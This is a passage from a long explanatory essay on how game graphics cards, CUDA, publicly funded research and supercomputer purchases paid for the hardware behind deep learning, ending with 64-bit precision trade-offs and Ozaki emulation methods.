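Few scientists wanted to learn computer graphics to multiply matrices. At Stanford, Buck and his colleagues wrote Brook, a language similar to C that let programmers use the graphics processor without dealing with triangles and textures. Buck moved to Nvidia in 2004 and led the work on Brook's successor, CUDA. He told The Next Platform that people in many industries would rather give up performance than learn a new language. The team therefore added as little as possible to C, mainly a way to mark a function that should run on the card and a way to start it.

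The programmer writes a function for one small piece of the work, such as one entry of a matrix, and the card runs thousands of copies, called threads, each on its own piece. Threads come in blocks, and those in the same block can exchange data through the fast memory. When some threads are waiting for data from the main memory, the card switches to others that are ready.

In November 2006, Nvidia introduced the GeForce 8800, a card with the kind of processors CUDA needed. Earlier cards had separate processors for vertices and pixels. A scene with many tiny triangles overloaded the vertex processors and left the pixel processors idle, while a scene with a few large triangles did the reverse. The GeForce 8800 GTX had 128 identical processors that could do either job, according to KubeDojo's *Chapter 42*. Nvidia also announced CUDA that November and released it to developers in 2007.

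Players benefited from the same processors whether or not anyone used CUDA. GfxSpeak's *2007: ATI, NVIDIA Reach for High Performance Computing Status* explains that DirectX 10, the Microsoft standard through which Windows games control a graphics card, treated the processors as a single pool. ATI was moving in the same direction and had announced its plans first. In September 2006 it presented a financial risk simulation that ran 16 times as fast on its cards, and an analysis of seismic data for oil and gas that ran 20 times as fast. Game graphics was therefore probably leading both companies to a chip that could run general programs. Nvidia differed mainly in how much it then spent on software.

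### What Nvidia earned and spent

Nvidia's financial years end in late January, so its fiscal 2008 covers almost all of 2007, CUDA's first year. Nvidia reported revenue of $4.1 billion for that fiscal year, up 34%, and a net profit of $797.6 million. About $710 million of the revenue came from chipsets, the supporting chips on a computer's main circuit board, according to Nvidia (2013). Most of the rest came from graphics. In early 2008, Nvidia sold 42% more GPUs than a year before, at average prices 10% higher, according to a transcript of its earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2009.

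The financial crisis ended this growth. Nvidia's revenue fell to $3.4 billion in fiscal 2009. In the last quarter, revenue was 60% lower than a year earlier and the company lost $147.7 million, according to a press release that TechPowerUp republished. Some of its laptop chips were also failing because of weak materials in their packaging. By January 2012, the failures had cost the company $475.9 million, according to Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2012 Form 10-K* (2012). Nvidia nonetheless kept developing CUDA.

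Nvidia (2013) reported that its sales recovered to $4.0 billion in fiscal 2012 and $4.28 billion in fiscal 2013. The company spent $1.147 billion, or 27% of sales, on research and development in fiscal 2013, according to comparative figures in its *GPU Business Delivers Across Gaming, Workstation, High-Performance Computing* (2014). Neural networks on game cards first attracted wide attention that year, long before AI became Nvidia's largest source of revenue.

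It is less certain how much of this money came from players. The GPU division earned $3.2 billion in fiscal 2013, about three quarters of the total, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA posts Q4 2013 earnings* (2013). Much of the rest came from processors for phones and tablets. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Annual and Fourth Quarter Fiscal Year 2013 Results* lists the GPU division's main products as GeForce chips for personal computers, Quadro for professional workstations, Tesla for scientific computing and GRID for servers. Not all GeForce chips went to players either, since many were in laptops that people used for other things.

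The revenue also gives a rough estimate of how many chips Nvidia sold. If the company received $50 for the average GPU (an assumed figure), $3.2 billion corresponds to 64 million GPUs in a year, and at $200 it corresponds to 16 million. Nvidia's research spending for the year then comes to between $18 and $72 per chip. Even 16 million is far above the highest break-even volume that Thompson and Spanuth calculated, which was one million, and is more than two thousand times the number of Lisp machines that all manufacturers had installed by 1988.

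### What CUDA cost before it had users

Nvidia did not list CUDA as a separate item in its results, so its cost has to be estimated. Part of the cost was fixed, because Nvidia had to pay the engineers who wrote the language and its libraries (collections of ready-made routines, for example for multiplying matrices). Buck recalled that he started a library team at the same time as CUDA. The rest grew with sales, because Nvidia put the circuits CUDA needed on every card, including those of players who never ran a CUDA program.

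Suppose, for illustration, that these circuits added 5% to the cost of making Nvidia's products. The true share may have been smaller, since games needed most of the same circuits. In fiscal 2008 the company kept 45.6% of its revenue after paying for production, so it spent about $2.2 billion on production. Five percent of that is $110 million, or about 14% of the year's net profit. Even a small addition is expensive when a company makes it to tens of millions of chips for a few thousand users.

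The first users came mainly from oil and gas, defence and scientific research. To serve them, Nvidia started its Tesla line and later added circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which physical simulations need but neural networks do not. In an annual report from about 2010, Nvidia counted 60,000 active developers using CUDA and more than 300 universities teaching it. By 2026 there were 6 million developers, according to Nvidia's *20 Years of CUDA* (2026).

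Nvidia made CUDA available on its gaming cards, not just on its expensive cards for professionals. A doctoral student could therefore learn CUDA on a card bought for games, and a laboratory could try an idea for a few hundred dollars. Buyers of the neural network chips of the early 1990s had to commit to the hardware before they knew whether it would be useful.

### Neural networks on game cards, 2009 and 2010

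Raina and colleagues at Stanford were among the first to train large networks with CUDA. They worked with deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Published examples had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and the group wanted to train networks with 100 million.

"Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors" compared a GTX 280 graphics card with the two-core processor in the same computer, which ran a highly optimised library for matrix arithmetic. Training the largest layer, with 45 million weights, on a million examples took almost 35 hours on the processor and 29 minutes on the card, which was 73 times as fast. For the smallest layer, with about 600,000 weights, the card was only 13 times as fast, because small matrices don't use enough of its capacity for parallel calculation. The gain also fell to about tenfold for networks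 in which each neuron received input from only a small patch of the image, since these required many small multiplications instead of a few large ones. The card cut the training time for a four-layer network of about 100 million weights from several weeks to around a day.

Raina and colleagues measured how quickly the networks trained, but not whether larger networks performed better. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, working in Lugano, Switzerland, tested this in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For years, researchers had lowered the error rate on MNIST with increasingly elaborate methods. Cireşan and colleagues returned to the plainest kind of network, made it much larger than usual, and trained it by backpropagation, which dates from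 before the neural network chips of the 1990s. They also stretched, rotated and distorted the training images slightly before each pass, so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

The researchers trained five networks of different shapes. The best had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and it misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record was 0.39%. Training it took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280, which did the main calculations 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor. At the main processor's speed, training would have taken more than six months. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), lowered the error further by combining several networks.

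The results are good evidence that large plain networks were no worse than the elaborate methods, but weak evidence that they were better, because the improvement from 0.39% to 0.35% amounts to only four digits in the test set. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

Their card updated up to 5 billion weights a second, about 27 times the rate Adaptive Solutions had reported for its CNAPS chip in 1991, although the two figures come from different networks and levels of precision. Successors to CNAPS might have been even faster if anyone had paid for them, but by 2010 researchers could buy a fast alternative in shops.

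Other groups were doing similar work. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, adapted convolutional networks to CUDA. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it needs fewer weights than a plain network but many multiplications. According to Cireşan and colleagues, the CUDA version ran about a hundred times as fast as a version on a main processor.

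### Two GTX 580 cards and the ImageNet contest

The result that convinced many other researchers came from a 2012 contest in recognising photographs. The contest used about 1.2 million training images from ImageNet, a collection that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had labelled by hand. Each program had to assign test images to 1,000 categories, with five guesses per image. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that their entry missed the right answer for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. People now usually call their network AlexNet.

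AlexNet had 60 million weights in eight layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto trained it in five to six days on two GTX 580 game cards. If each card was about 40 times as fast as a main processor, as in the Lugano experiments, the same training would have taken more than a year on one processor. A large university cluster could have shortened that, but the team also had to repeat the training many times to find the version that worked best.

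The cards also determined the structure of the network. Each had three gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the neurons on each of two cards and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. This network's error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a network that fitted on one card and had about half as many neurons in most of its convolutional layers. They wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to wait for training. Three gigabytes was plenty for the games of 2012, and Nvidia was unlikely to make a card with more for a few researchers.

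Several things besides the cards contributed to the result. A simpler function for the neurons' output made a smaller test network learn six times as fast. A method called dropout, which randomly switches off half the neurons in some layers during training, kept the network from memorising its examples. ImageNet was also new, and collections of labelled images had until recently contained only tens of thousands of images. The methods would have worked on any hardware, but the team needed fast hardware to test them on a network of this size. They expected to get better results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and larger collections of images.

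### Google's thousand machines and Stanford's three

A rich company could train large networks without game cards. In 2012 researchers at Google and Stanford trained one for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The network had more than a billion weights and learned from ten million images taken from YouTube videos. Some of its neurons came to respond to human faces or to cats, although the images had no labels.

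A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a similar network at Stanford in a couple of days, using three machines with four GTX 680 game cards each. They described the work in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, where "COTS" stands for commodity off-the-shelf. The network had 1.8 billion weights. Its best neuron for faces classified images as containing a face or not with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for guessing.

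Google's equipment cost about $1 million and the Stanford system about $20,000, according to Wired figures repeated in The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013). The Register applied the lower figure to a cluster of 16 machines with 64 cards, which is hard to believe because it would leave only $313 for each card even if the computers cost nothing. R&D World (2013) compared Google's thousand servers with three at Stanford, and $20,000 fits three machines much better, at under $7,000 each. If the $20,000 paid for those three, game cards reduced the price of the experiment about fiftyfold.

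The cards alone cannot explain the whole difference. Twelve of them replaced 16,000 cores, or more than 1,300 cores each. In tests by Raina and colleagues, an older card was at most 130 times as fast as a single core. The GTX 680 was newer, but much of the remaining gap probably arose because Google had spread its network over a thousand computers, which had to keep exchanging results.

Coates and colleagues also had trouble with communication between machines. A card could calculate adjustments to 250 million weights in milliseconds for each image, but sending them to another machine over an ordinary office network would have taken at least eight seconds. The team therefore connected the machines with InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers, and gave each card its own part of every image to work on. They also grouped neurons that took input from the same patch of the image into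 blocks, so that the cards could do large matrix multiplications instead of many small ones. The code for these multiplications followed routines other researchers had written for scientific computing.

AI researchers had to use whatever cards were made for games, and each new generation was not necessarily better for their work. On the main calculation, a GTX 580 set to run above its normal speed reached 1,015 billion operations a second, while the newer GTX 680 reached 885 billion.

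With all 16 machines, Coates and colleagues could train a network of 11 billion weights in about three days. Surprisingly, it recognised faces, bodies and cats less well than the smaller one, and its accuracy on faces was 86.5%. They suspected a network of that size needed new methods. Cheap hardware made such failures affordable, and they hoped many more groups would now try to find out what large networks were good for. Bryan Catanzaro, a member of the team, worked at Nvidia, which later turned similar code into cuDNN, a library for neural networks. By then the company was writing software specifically for AI, though it still sold its chips mostly for games.

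### Did players or governments pay for it?

More than thirty years of government-funded university research led directly to computing on GPUs, according to a 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM* by Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and Pat Hanrahan, a Stanford graphics researcher who worked with Buck on Brook. They credit this research rather than gamers, who are often said to have paid for deep learning.

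Jim Clark and his students designed the Geometry Engine chip at Stanford in the early 1980s with money from DARPA. It performed the first step of the graphics pipeline, multiplying each vertex by a 4 × 4 matrix. Clark founded Silicon Graphics to sell workstations based on it, and some of the company's engineers later helped start 3dfx.

A second line of research dealt with parallel computing in general. In the 1990s Dally developed stream processing, in which data flows through a series of small programs and each passes its results directly to the next without going through main memory. His group built a processor called Imagine to test the idea. They then designed Merrimac, a supercomputer based on the same principle, and originally developed Brook for it. In *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation*, a set of slides for the board of the US National Science Foundation, Dally (2025)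 lists DARPA as the funder of the stream processing work and the Department of Energy as the funder of Merrimac and Brook.

According to the same slides, these ideas reached Nvidia through Dally, who advised the company in 2003 on NV50, the design that became the GeForce 8800, and through Buck, who joined a year later. Computer Graphics World's *The Evolution of the GPU* says Dally's research also inspired graphics chips from ATI and the processor in the PlayStation 3.

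Dally and Hanrahan did much of the research they credit, so they have a stake in this account. But the sequence of projects, funders and job changes is specific, and it makes a strong case that CUDA came out of publicly funded work. The case is weaker for the chip itself, because game developers had their own reasons to want programmable cards and Microsoft's standard pushed ATI and Nvidia toward identical processors. Oh and Jung ran their network on a game card without Brook or CUDA. Without the public research, fast, programmable cards would probably still have been available by about 2007, but researchers would have found them harder to use, perhaps for several years.

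Government orders could hardly have replaced game sales in paying for the cards' development. In 2012 the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory installed Titan, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Covering one year of Nvidia's research spending from that order alone would have added about $61,000 to the price of each chip. Some of that research went into phone processors and other products, but even a quarter of that increase would have made the chips too expensive for most AI laboratories. Imagine and Merrimac used many of the same ideas as the GeForce 8800, but neither became a product that an AI researcher could buy.

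Public funders contributed again at the last stage, when researchers bought the finished cards. DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research supported Raina and colleagues, and a Swiss government commission supported Cireşan and colleagues. These grants achieved so much because they had to cover little more than salaries and a few cards. The popular claim is therefore right about the most expensive part, which was repeatedly designing and mass-producing the chips. This holds if "gamers" includes everyone who bought a computer with an Nvidia chip. But the claim leaves out the programming language that made the chips usable and the people who thought of training neural networks on them, and taxpayers funded much of both.

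## Scientific and military simulation, and the PlayStation 3 chip

Weapons laboratories, weather services and oil companies buy computers to simulate physical processes. They buy far fewer chips than game players do, but they pay more for each and need features that games don't. AI later came to depend on some of these features, such as fast links between processors, but did not need the 64-bit arithmetic that most simulations require. Some of these buyers also tried the Cell processor from Sony's PlayStation 3. The console sold in the tens of millions, but its processor contributed almost nothing to AI.

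### What a simulation needs

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure and wind in each. At each short time step, it calculates new values for a box from the old values there and in the neighbouring boxes. On a large computer, each processor handles one block of the atmosphere. If the block is 100 boxes long, wide and high, the processor updates a million boxes per step and has to exchange values for the 60,000 or so on the surface. With a thousand times as many processors, each block is 10 boxes across. Each processor then updates 1,000 boxes, a thousandth as many, but exchanges values for about 600, a hundredth as many, so a simulation depends more on the links between processors as it uses more of them.

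Training one neural network on several processors raises a similar problem, so Coates and colleagues connected their machines with the InfiniBand links that supercomputer centres were already buying.

Simulation buyers also want error correction. Cosmic rays and electrical noise occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory. In a game this might spoil one pixel for a sixtieth of a second, but in a simulation the wrong value affects the neighbouring boxes at the next step and can ruin weeks of work. Error-correcting memory usually stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which is enough to find and repair any single wrong bit. Nvidia added it to its GPUs for scientific computing in 2010. AlexNet was trained on game cards without it, but companies that train a model on thousands of chips for months rely on it too.

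The third requirement is precision. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about 7 and a 16-bit number about 3. Simulations keep adding small changes to large quantities, and a format with too few digits can lose those changes entirely. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 equals 2,048, because the format has room for only 11 significant binary digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same thing happens at 16,777,216. Most simulations of molecules, fluids and mechanical structures depend on 64-bit numbers, according to *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024). For neural networks, AI chips typically multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits, which avoids the worst of the loss.

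The chip area a multiplier needs grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits it handles. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and a 16-bit number has 11, so a 64-bit multiplier needs about (53/11)², or 23, times the area of a 16-bit one. A designer who serves both simulation and AI has to decide how much of the chip to give each.

### A $400 million chip for a games console

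Sony, IBM and Toshiba began discussing a joint processor in the summer of 2000. Sony's games division envisioned 1,000 times the performance of the PlayStation 2, and the partners set an objective of 100 times, according to *Introduction to the Cell multiprocessor* (Kahle, Day and colleagues). In March 2001 they opened a design centre in Austin, Texas, with a joint investment of about $400 million. *A novel SIMD architecture for the Cell heterogeneous chip-multiprocessor* (Gschwind, Hofstee and colleagues, 2005) reports that more than 400 people worked on the chip. Sony sold more than 87 million PlayStation 3 consoles, so the investment came to less than $5 per console.

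Cell had one conventional processor core, which ran the operating system, and eight small processors for arithmetic. The design was mainly a response to slow memory. A number from main memory could take hundreds of clock cycles to arrive, and an ordinary processor could have only a few requests under way at once. In an example from Kahle and colleagues, a processor with eight requests under way, each for 128 bytes and taking 1,024 cycles, receives one byte per cycle. At Cell's clock speed of 3.2 gigahertz, that is 3.2 gigabytes a second, an eighth of what its memory could deliver. Cell therefore gave each small processor 256 kilobytes of its own memory and a separate circuit for copying data in and out, so the chip could keep more than 100 transfers going at once.

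On paper, this suited neural networks well. The chip performed over 200 billion 32-bit operations a second, or about 100 billion multiplications, each with an addition. Its main memory supplied up to 6.4 billion four-byte numbers a second, so a program had to use each number about 16 times to keep the processors busy. Multiplying matrices in blocks, as on a graphics card, made this easy, since each small processor had room for 64 × 64 blocks, which use each number 32 times. Cell performed only a little over 20 billion operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic, which games rarely needed.

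### Roadrunner and the Air Force's consoles

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico needed 64-bit arithmetic to simulate how American nuclear weapons age. IBM designed a variant of the PlayStation 3 chip for the laboratory, the PowerXCell 8i, which performed about 100 billion 64-bit operations a second. The laboratory's Roadrunner supercomputer combined 12,960 of these chips with 6,480 ordinary AMD processors and cost about $100 million. In May 2008 it became the first computer to sustain a million billion 64-bit operations a second on Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations.

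Los Alamos could hardly have ordered such a chip without the games market. The original $400 million for the design was four times the cost of the finished Roadrunner machine, and charging it all to Roadrunner would have added about $31,000 to the price of each processor.

Other buyers used the consoles themselves. Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install the Linux operating system and run their own programs on it. From 2009 the console cost $299, far less than a server of similar speed, partly because Sony expected to earn its profit on games. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory connected 1,760 consoles with 168 GPUs and 84 servers in Rome, New York. The system, called the Condor Cluster, cost about $2 million and performed about 500 trillion operations a second. The Air Force used it mostly to process radar and satellite images, but also for some AI research.

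Consoles had serious limits as research computers. Each had 256 megabytes of main memory. The network that Raina and colleagues trained on a graphics card in 2009 had about 100 million weights, which alone needed 400 megabytes. Linux programs could use only six of Cell's eight small processors. The PlayStation 3 also contained an Nvidia graphics chip, but Sony blocked Linux from using most of the chip's functions.

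### Why Cell had no successor

Programming Cell was hard. Turley (2006), the editor of a magazine for engineers, compared it to programming nine different processors at once and making them cooperate. Programmers had to divide the work among the small processors, fit each one's instructions and data into 256 kilobytes, and schedule every transfer so that the next block arrived while the processor was working on the previous one. CUDA programmers had less of this work because the graphics card switched between threads automatically.

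The three companies tried to attract other users. Kahle and colleagues describe an open, Linux-based set of programming tools, and they wanted the design to last well beyond its first version. But every PlayStation 3 game had to run on every PlayStation 3, so Sony could not sell a faster model. It used better process nodes to make the same chip smaller and cheaper. Players' spending therefore funded seven years of cost reductions but no gain in speed. People who bought PC graphics cards, by contrast, expected a faster one every year or two, and CUDA programs usually ran on the new card without changes.

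IBM had planned a version of the Cell with 32 small processors but dropped it in 2009. Sony's PlayStation 4, released in 2013, used an AMD chip with ordinary processor cores and a GPU. No other product sold enough to pay for a new Cell.

Sony also withdrew Linux support. A slimmer console launched in 2009 lacked it, and an update in April 2010 removed it from older models, which Sony said was for security reasons. Owners who refused the update lost access to online games. The Air Force could skip the update, but it could no longer replace a broken console with a new one. Sony had little reason to accommodate such customers, who bought cheap consoles and no games. The loss to AI was probably small, because researchers were already training networks on graphics cards, which had more memory and improved faster.

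### From oil exploration to Titan

Oil exploration was among the first uses of GPUs for calculation. Crews send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes, and a computer simulates the waves to work out where the layers of rock lie. The recordings are noisy enough that 32-bit numbers usually suffice, which mattered because Nvidia's GPUs had no 64-bit circuits until 2008, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). GPUs also sped up medical imaging. In a test at the University of Massachusetts, a workstation with a CUDA card combined flat X-ray pictures into a three-dimensional one in five minutes, compared with five hours on an ordinary workstation, GfxSpeak reported in 2007.

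Supercomputer centres were more hesitant. The University of Illinois turned to GPUs for its Blue Waters machine after losing the corporate partner that was to build a conventional one. *The GPU Computing Revolution* (2025), from the university's Coordinated Science Laboratory, calls the decision controversial and risky. Most of the machine's nodes still had only ordinary processors.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory went further with Titan in 2012. Each of its 18,688 nodes paired an AMD processor with an Nvidia K20X, a GPU that could perform 1.31 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The GPUs supplied about 90% of the machine's peak speed.

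The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* credits such centres with laying the groundwork for AI on GPUs, "however unintentionally". Their demands contributed more than their money. If Nvidia received $3,000 for each of Titan's GPUs (an assumed price), the order brought in $56 million, or 1.3% of its revenue in fiscal 2013. But Nvidia had started its Tesla line for such customers when hardly anyone bought servers for neural networks, and AI companies later bought the same line of products. Without demand from simulation, Nvidia would probably have had to develop the line after 2012, which might have taken a few years.

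Summit followed at Oak Ridge in 2018 with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs. Each GPU could perform 7.8 trillion 64-bit operations a second, for a total of about 216 quadrillion. The V100 also had tensor cores, circuits Nvidia had added for AI that multiply small matrices of 16-bit numbers. Using these, the GPUs could together reach a peak of 3,500 quadrillion operations a second, 16 times as many.

By 2018, scientific simulation was already benefiting from the low-precision circuits that AI customers had paid for. To solve a large set of equations, a program can first find a rough answer in 16-bit arithmetic. It then calculates in 64 bits how far off this answer is, solves for a correction in 16 bits, and repeats until the error is small enough. On a V100, this raised the speed of solving 32,000 equations from 6.6 to 34.6 trillion operations a second, according to Dongarra and colleagues, four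 of whom work at Nvidia.

### What the US Department of Energy paid to develop

The Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories as well as Oak Ridge, also paid chip companies for research years before it bought their machines. Its FastForward programme awarded about $62 million in 2012 to AMD, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and the storage company Whamcloud, and a second round in 2014 added about $100 million. In 2017, PathForward gave $258 million over three years to AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel and Nvidia. The companies had to cover at least 40% of the total cost, so the total was at least $430 million.

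These sums were small compared with the companies' own budgets. If the six shared the PathForward money equally, Nvidia received about $14 million a year, or 1.2% of its research spending in fiscal 2013, and its budget had grown since. Such contracts can still influence a design if they pay for work that a company would otherwise postpone. The companies have published only part of what they did with the money, so it is difficult to trace particular features to it.

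The clearest case is AMD, which used some of its funding to study packages that combine ordinary processors, GPUs and stacked memory. Its MI300A is one of these packages and runs in El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories. AMD replaced the ordinary processor cores with more GPU circuits to make the MI300X, which it sells to AI companies.

Nvidia's NVLink, a fast connection between chips, is less closely tied to the department. In 2014 the department chose designs for Summit and its sister machine Sierra that depended on NVLink, two years before Nvidia sold a GPU with it. Both machines used it to couple IBM processors closely with V100 GPUs, as Dongarra and colleagues describe. NVLink now joins 72 GPUs in a single rack for AI. The department was an early and prestigious customer, but Nvidia had announced NVLink several months before the order and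 might well have developed it anyway.

The department's influence is weakest for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the processor. AMD used HBM in a graphics card for games in 2015, before Nvidia introduced it in data-centre GPUs in 2016. Simulation programs did need it, since most of them spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

### How 64-bit speed fell behind

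Nvidia's GPUs improved for both simulation and AI until 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues examined 102 of its data-centre GPUs and found that speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while 64-bit speed took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double, depending on how many 64-bit circuits a model had. Among the fastest GPUs, 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 and then fell.

The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations a second. The first three rows are from Dongarra and colleagues, and the others are from Nvidia's specifications for racks of 72 Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra or Rubin GPUs. All the speeds exclude a technique that doubles the rated speed when half the numbers are zero.

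| GPU | Year | 64-bit | 16-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit speed relative to 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | 125 | – | 16 times |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | – | 16 times |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | – | 15 times |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 40 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 63 times |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 1.4 | 2,500 | 15,000 | 1,800 times |
| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 4,000 | 35,000 | 121 times |

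In the clearest example of this trade-off, Nvidia made Blackwell Ultra 50% faster than Blackwell in 4-bit arithmetic but about 97% slower in 64-bit arithmetic. Rubin restored much of the 64-bit speed, and Nvidia promotes it to supercomputer centres for simulation as well as AI. Rubin still has only half the 64-bit speed of the H100, which is four years older.

Buyers also pay more for the 64-bit capacity that remains. The Next Platform estimated in 2025 that a trillion 64-bit operations a second cost $291 on an H100, $875 on a B200, a version of Blackwell, and $138 on AMD's MI300X. These figures rely on guesses about what customers pay, and they assume that the work is matrix multiplication, for which the H100 and MI300X have extra circuits.

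Lower 64-bit speed does not slow a program if the chip can still process data as fast as memory delivers it, but Blackwell Ultra can fall short of that. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of a calculation like one in a weather model, in which each box depends on itself and its six neighbours. The calculation performs about half an operation for every byte it reads, so memory that delivers 8 trillion bytes a second could support 4 trillion operations a second. The chip can do no more than about 1.3 trillion, so two thirds of the memory's speed is wasted. Rubin does not have this problem, because its memory delivers 19.2 trillion bytes a second, which would support 9.6 trillion operations, well below the chip's limit of 33 trillion.

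Other programs do more arithmetic per byte. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, measured 131 pieces of simulation code on an AMD GPU, where memory speed limited most of them. They projected that arithmetic would instead limit about 50 on Rubin and roughly 100 on AMD's new AI chip, the MI455X. They assumed slightly faster memory for Rubin than Nvidia now lists, so 50 is probably a little too high.

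RIKEN is the Japanese institute planning the country's next large supercomputer. A slide from its *FugakuNEXT 5th ApplicationSeminar* (2025) described high-precision performance as stagnating and raised the question of how simulation programs could thrive under such conditions.

### Imitating 64-bit arithmetic

One solution is to assemble 64-bit results from many low-precision ones. The main methods for doing this are named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. Simulation scientists are now rewriting their programs to suit AI chips, as AI researchers once did for graphics chips.

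The first Ozaki method cuts each long number into short slices. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 using only two-digit numbers, for example, one can split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, multiply each part of the first by each part of the second, and add the four products after appending the right number of zeros to each. For 64-bit accuracy with 8-bit slices, each matrix needs seven or eight slices. The method then takes up to 64 matrix multiplications instead of one, although a program can skip those that hardly affect the result.

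The second method needs fewer multiplications. It replaces each number with its remainders after division by several divisors, no two of which share a common factor. To multiply 17 by 23, for example, a program could divide both by 7, 8 and 9. The remainders are 3, 1 and 8 for 17, and 2, 7 and 5 for 23. Multiplying these in pairs gives 6, 7 and 40, and 40 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 9. The correct product, 391, is the only whole number below 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 with the remainders 6, 7 and 4. For 64-bit accuracy, a program needs 15 or 16 divisors, most of them close to 255, and one matrix multiplication for each.

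Programmers first did these multiplications with 8-bit integers. Nvidia then reduced integer speed as well, from 720 million billion 8-bit integer operations a second in a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs to 24 million billion in a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) therefore adapts the second method to 8-bit floating-point numbers, which AI companies use heavily.

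Emulation works well for large matrices. Dongarra and colleagues ran Linpack on a B200 at 68.4 trillion operations a second with emulation, compared with 34.5 trillion on its 64-bit circuits, and used less energy per operation. In tests by Świrydowicz and colleagues, Blackwell Ultra used emulation to multiply matrices with 32,768 rows at 74 trillion operations a second, 67 times its native speed and twice the speed of the B200's 64-bit circuits. With 4,096 rows, emulation on Blackwell Ultra was slightly slower than the B200's circuits, because preparing and reassembling the numbers takes a larger share of the time.

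Memory remains a limit even when arithmetic gets faster. For matrices with 40,960 rows, the data grew from 37.5 gigabytes to between 100 and 120. Glenn K. Lockwood's *Ozaki scheme* points out that many simulations already run short of memory. *EmuGEMM* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) reduced a related problem by combining steps so that intermediate results did not have to travel to main memory and back. For matrices of complex numbers, it ran up to 5.5 times as fast on Blackwell as Nvidia's standard 64-bit routine.

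Emulation was usually as accurate as ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, but Świrydowicz and colleagues found inputs that made it fail. They multiplied the columns of one matrix by widely different powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same amounts, which should leave the product unchanged. The 64-bit circuits gave the same answer as before. Emulation became less accurate as the range of factors widened, and was badly wrong once the factors reached about 2³⁴, or 17 billion.

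Świrydowicz and colleagues say that less than 10% of simulation consists of large matrix multiplications. Such multiplications dominated only one of the eleven applications and benchmarks they studied. Eleven programs cannot represent all of simulation, and the researchers work for AMD, which is about to sell a chip with fast 64-bit circuits, so their timings are better evidence than the percentage.

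Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's computing centre, thinks emulation can be used much more widely. He argues that programmers can rewrite most of the common calculations in simulation as 8-bit matrix multiplications, including many that spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. If the intermediate numbers stay on the chip, the extra arithmetic happens during the wait and adds almost no time. He estimates that emulation raises the maximum speed of 64-bit matrix work to about 135 trillion operations a second on Blackwell Ultra and 473 trillion on Rubin, though Nvidia's figure for Rubin is only about 200 trillion.

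Matsuoka bases his case mostly on a mathematical model, and he concedes exceptions. With current software, calculations on matrices that are mostly zeros often run better on the 64-bit circuits. An emulated three-dimensional Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves and is common in physics, would take 4.9 to 6.7 times as long on Blackwell Ultra as the minimum set by the chip's memory speed. Even that would be faster than using the few 64-bit circuits the chip has left. Until he or others have measured complete programs, a laboratory that runs a wide range of simulations has good reason to want real 64-bit circuits. Matsuoka says the Department of Energy treats emulation as a fallback for its Genesis Mission.

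AMD is betting that enough buyers will pay for 64-bit circuits. AMD (2026) says its MI430X will perform more than 200 trillion native 64-bit operations a second, about six times as many as Rubin. The MI455X, the AI chip in the same family, performs only 5 trillion. AMD can share much of the design work between the two, but it has to recover the MI430X's extra cost from far fewer customers, as IBM had to with the Cell variant for Roadrunner.

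## Financial trading and spreadsheets

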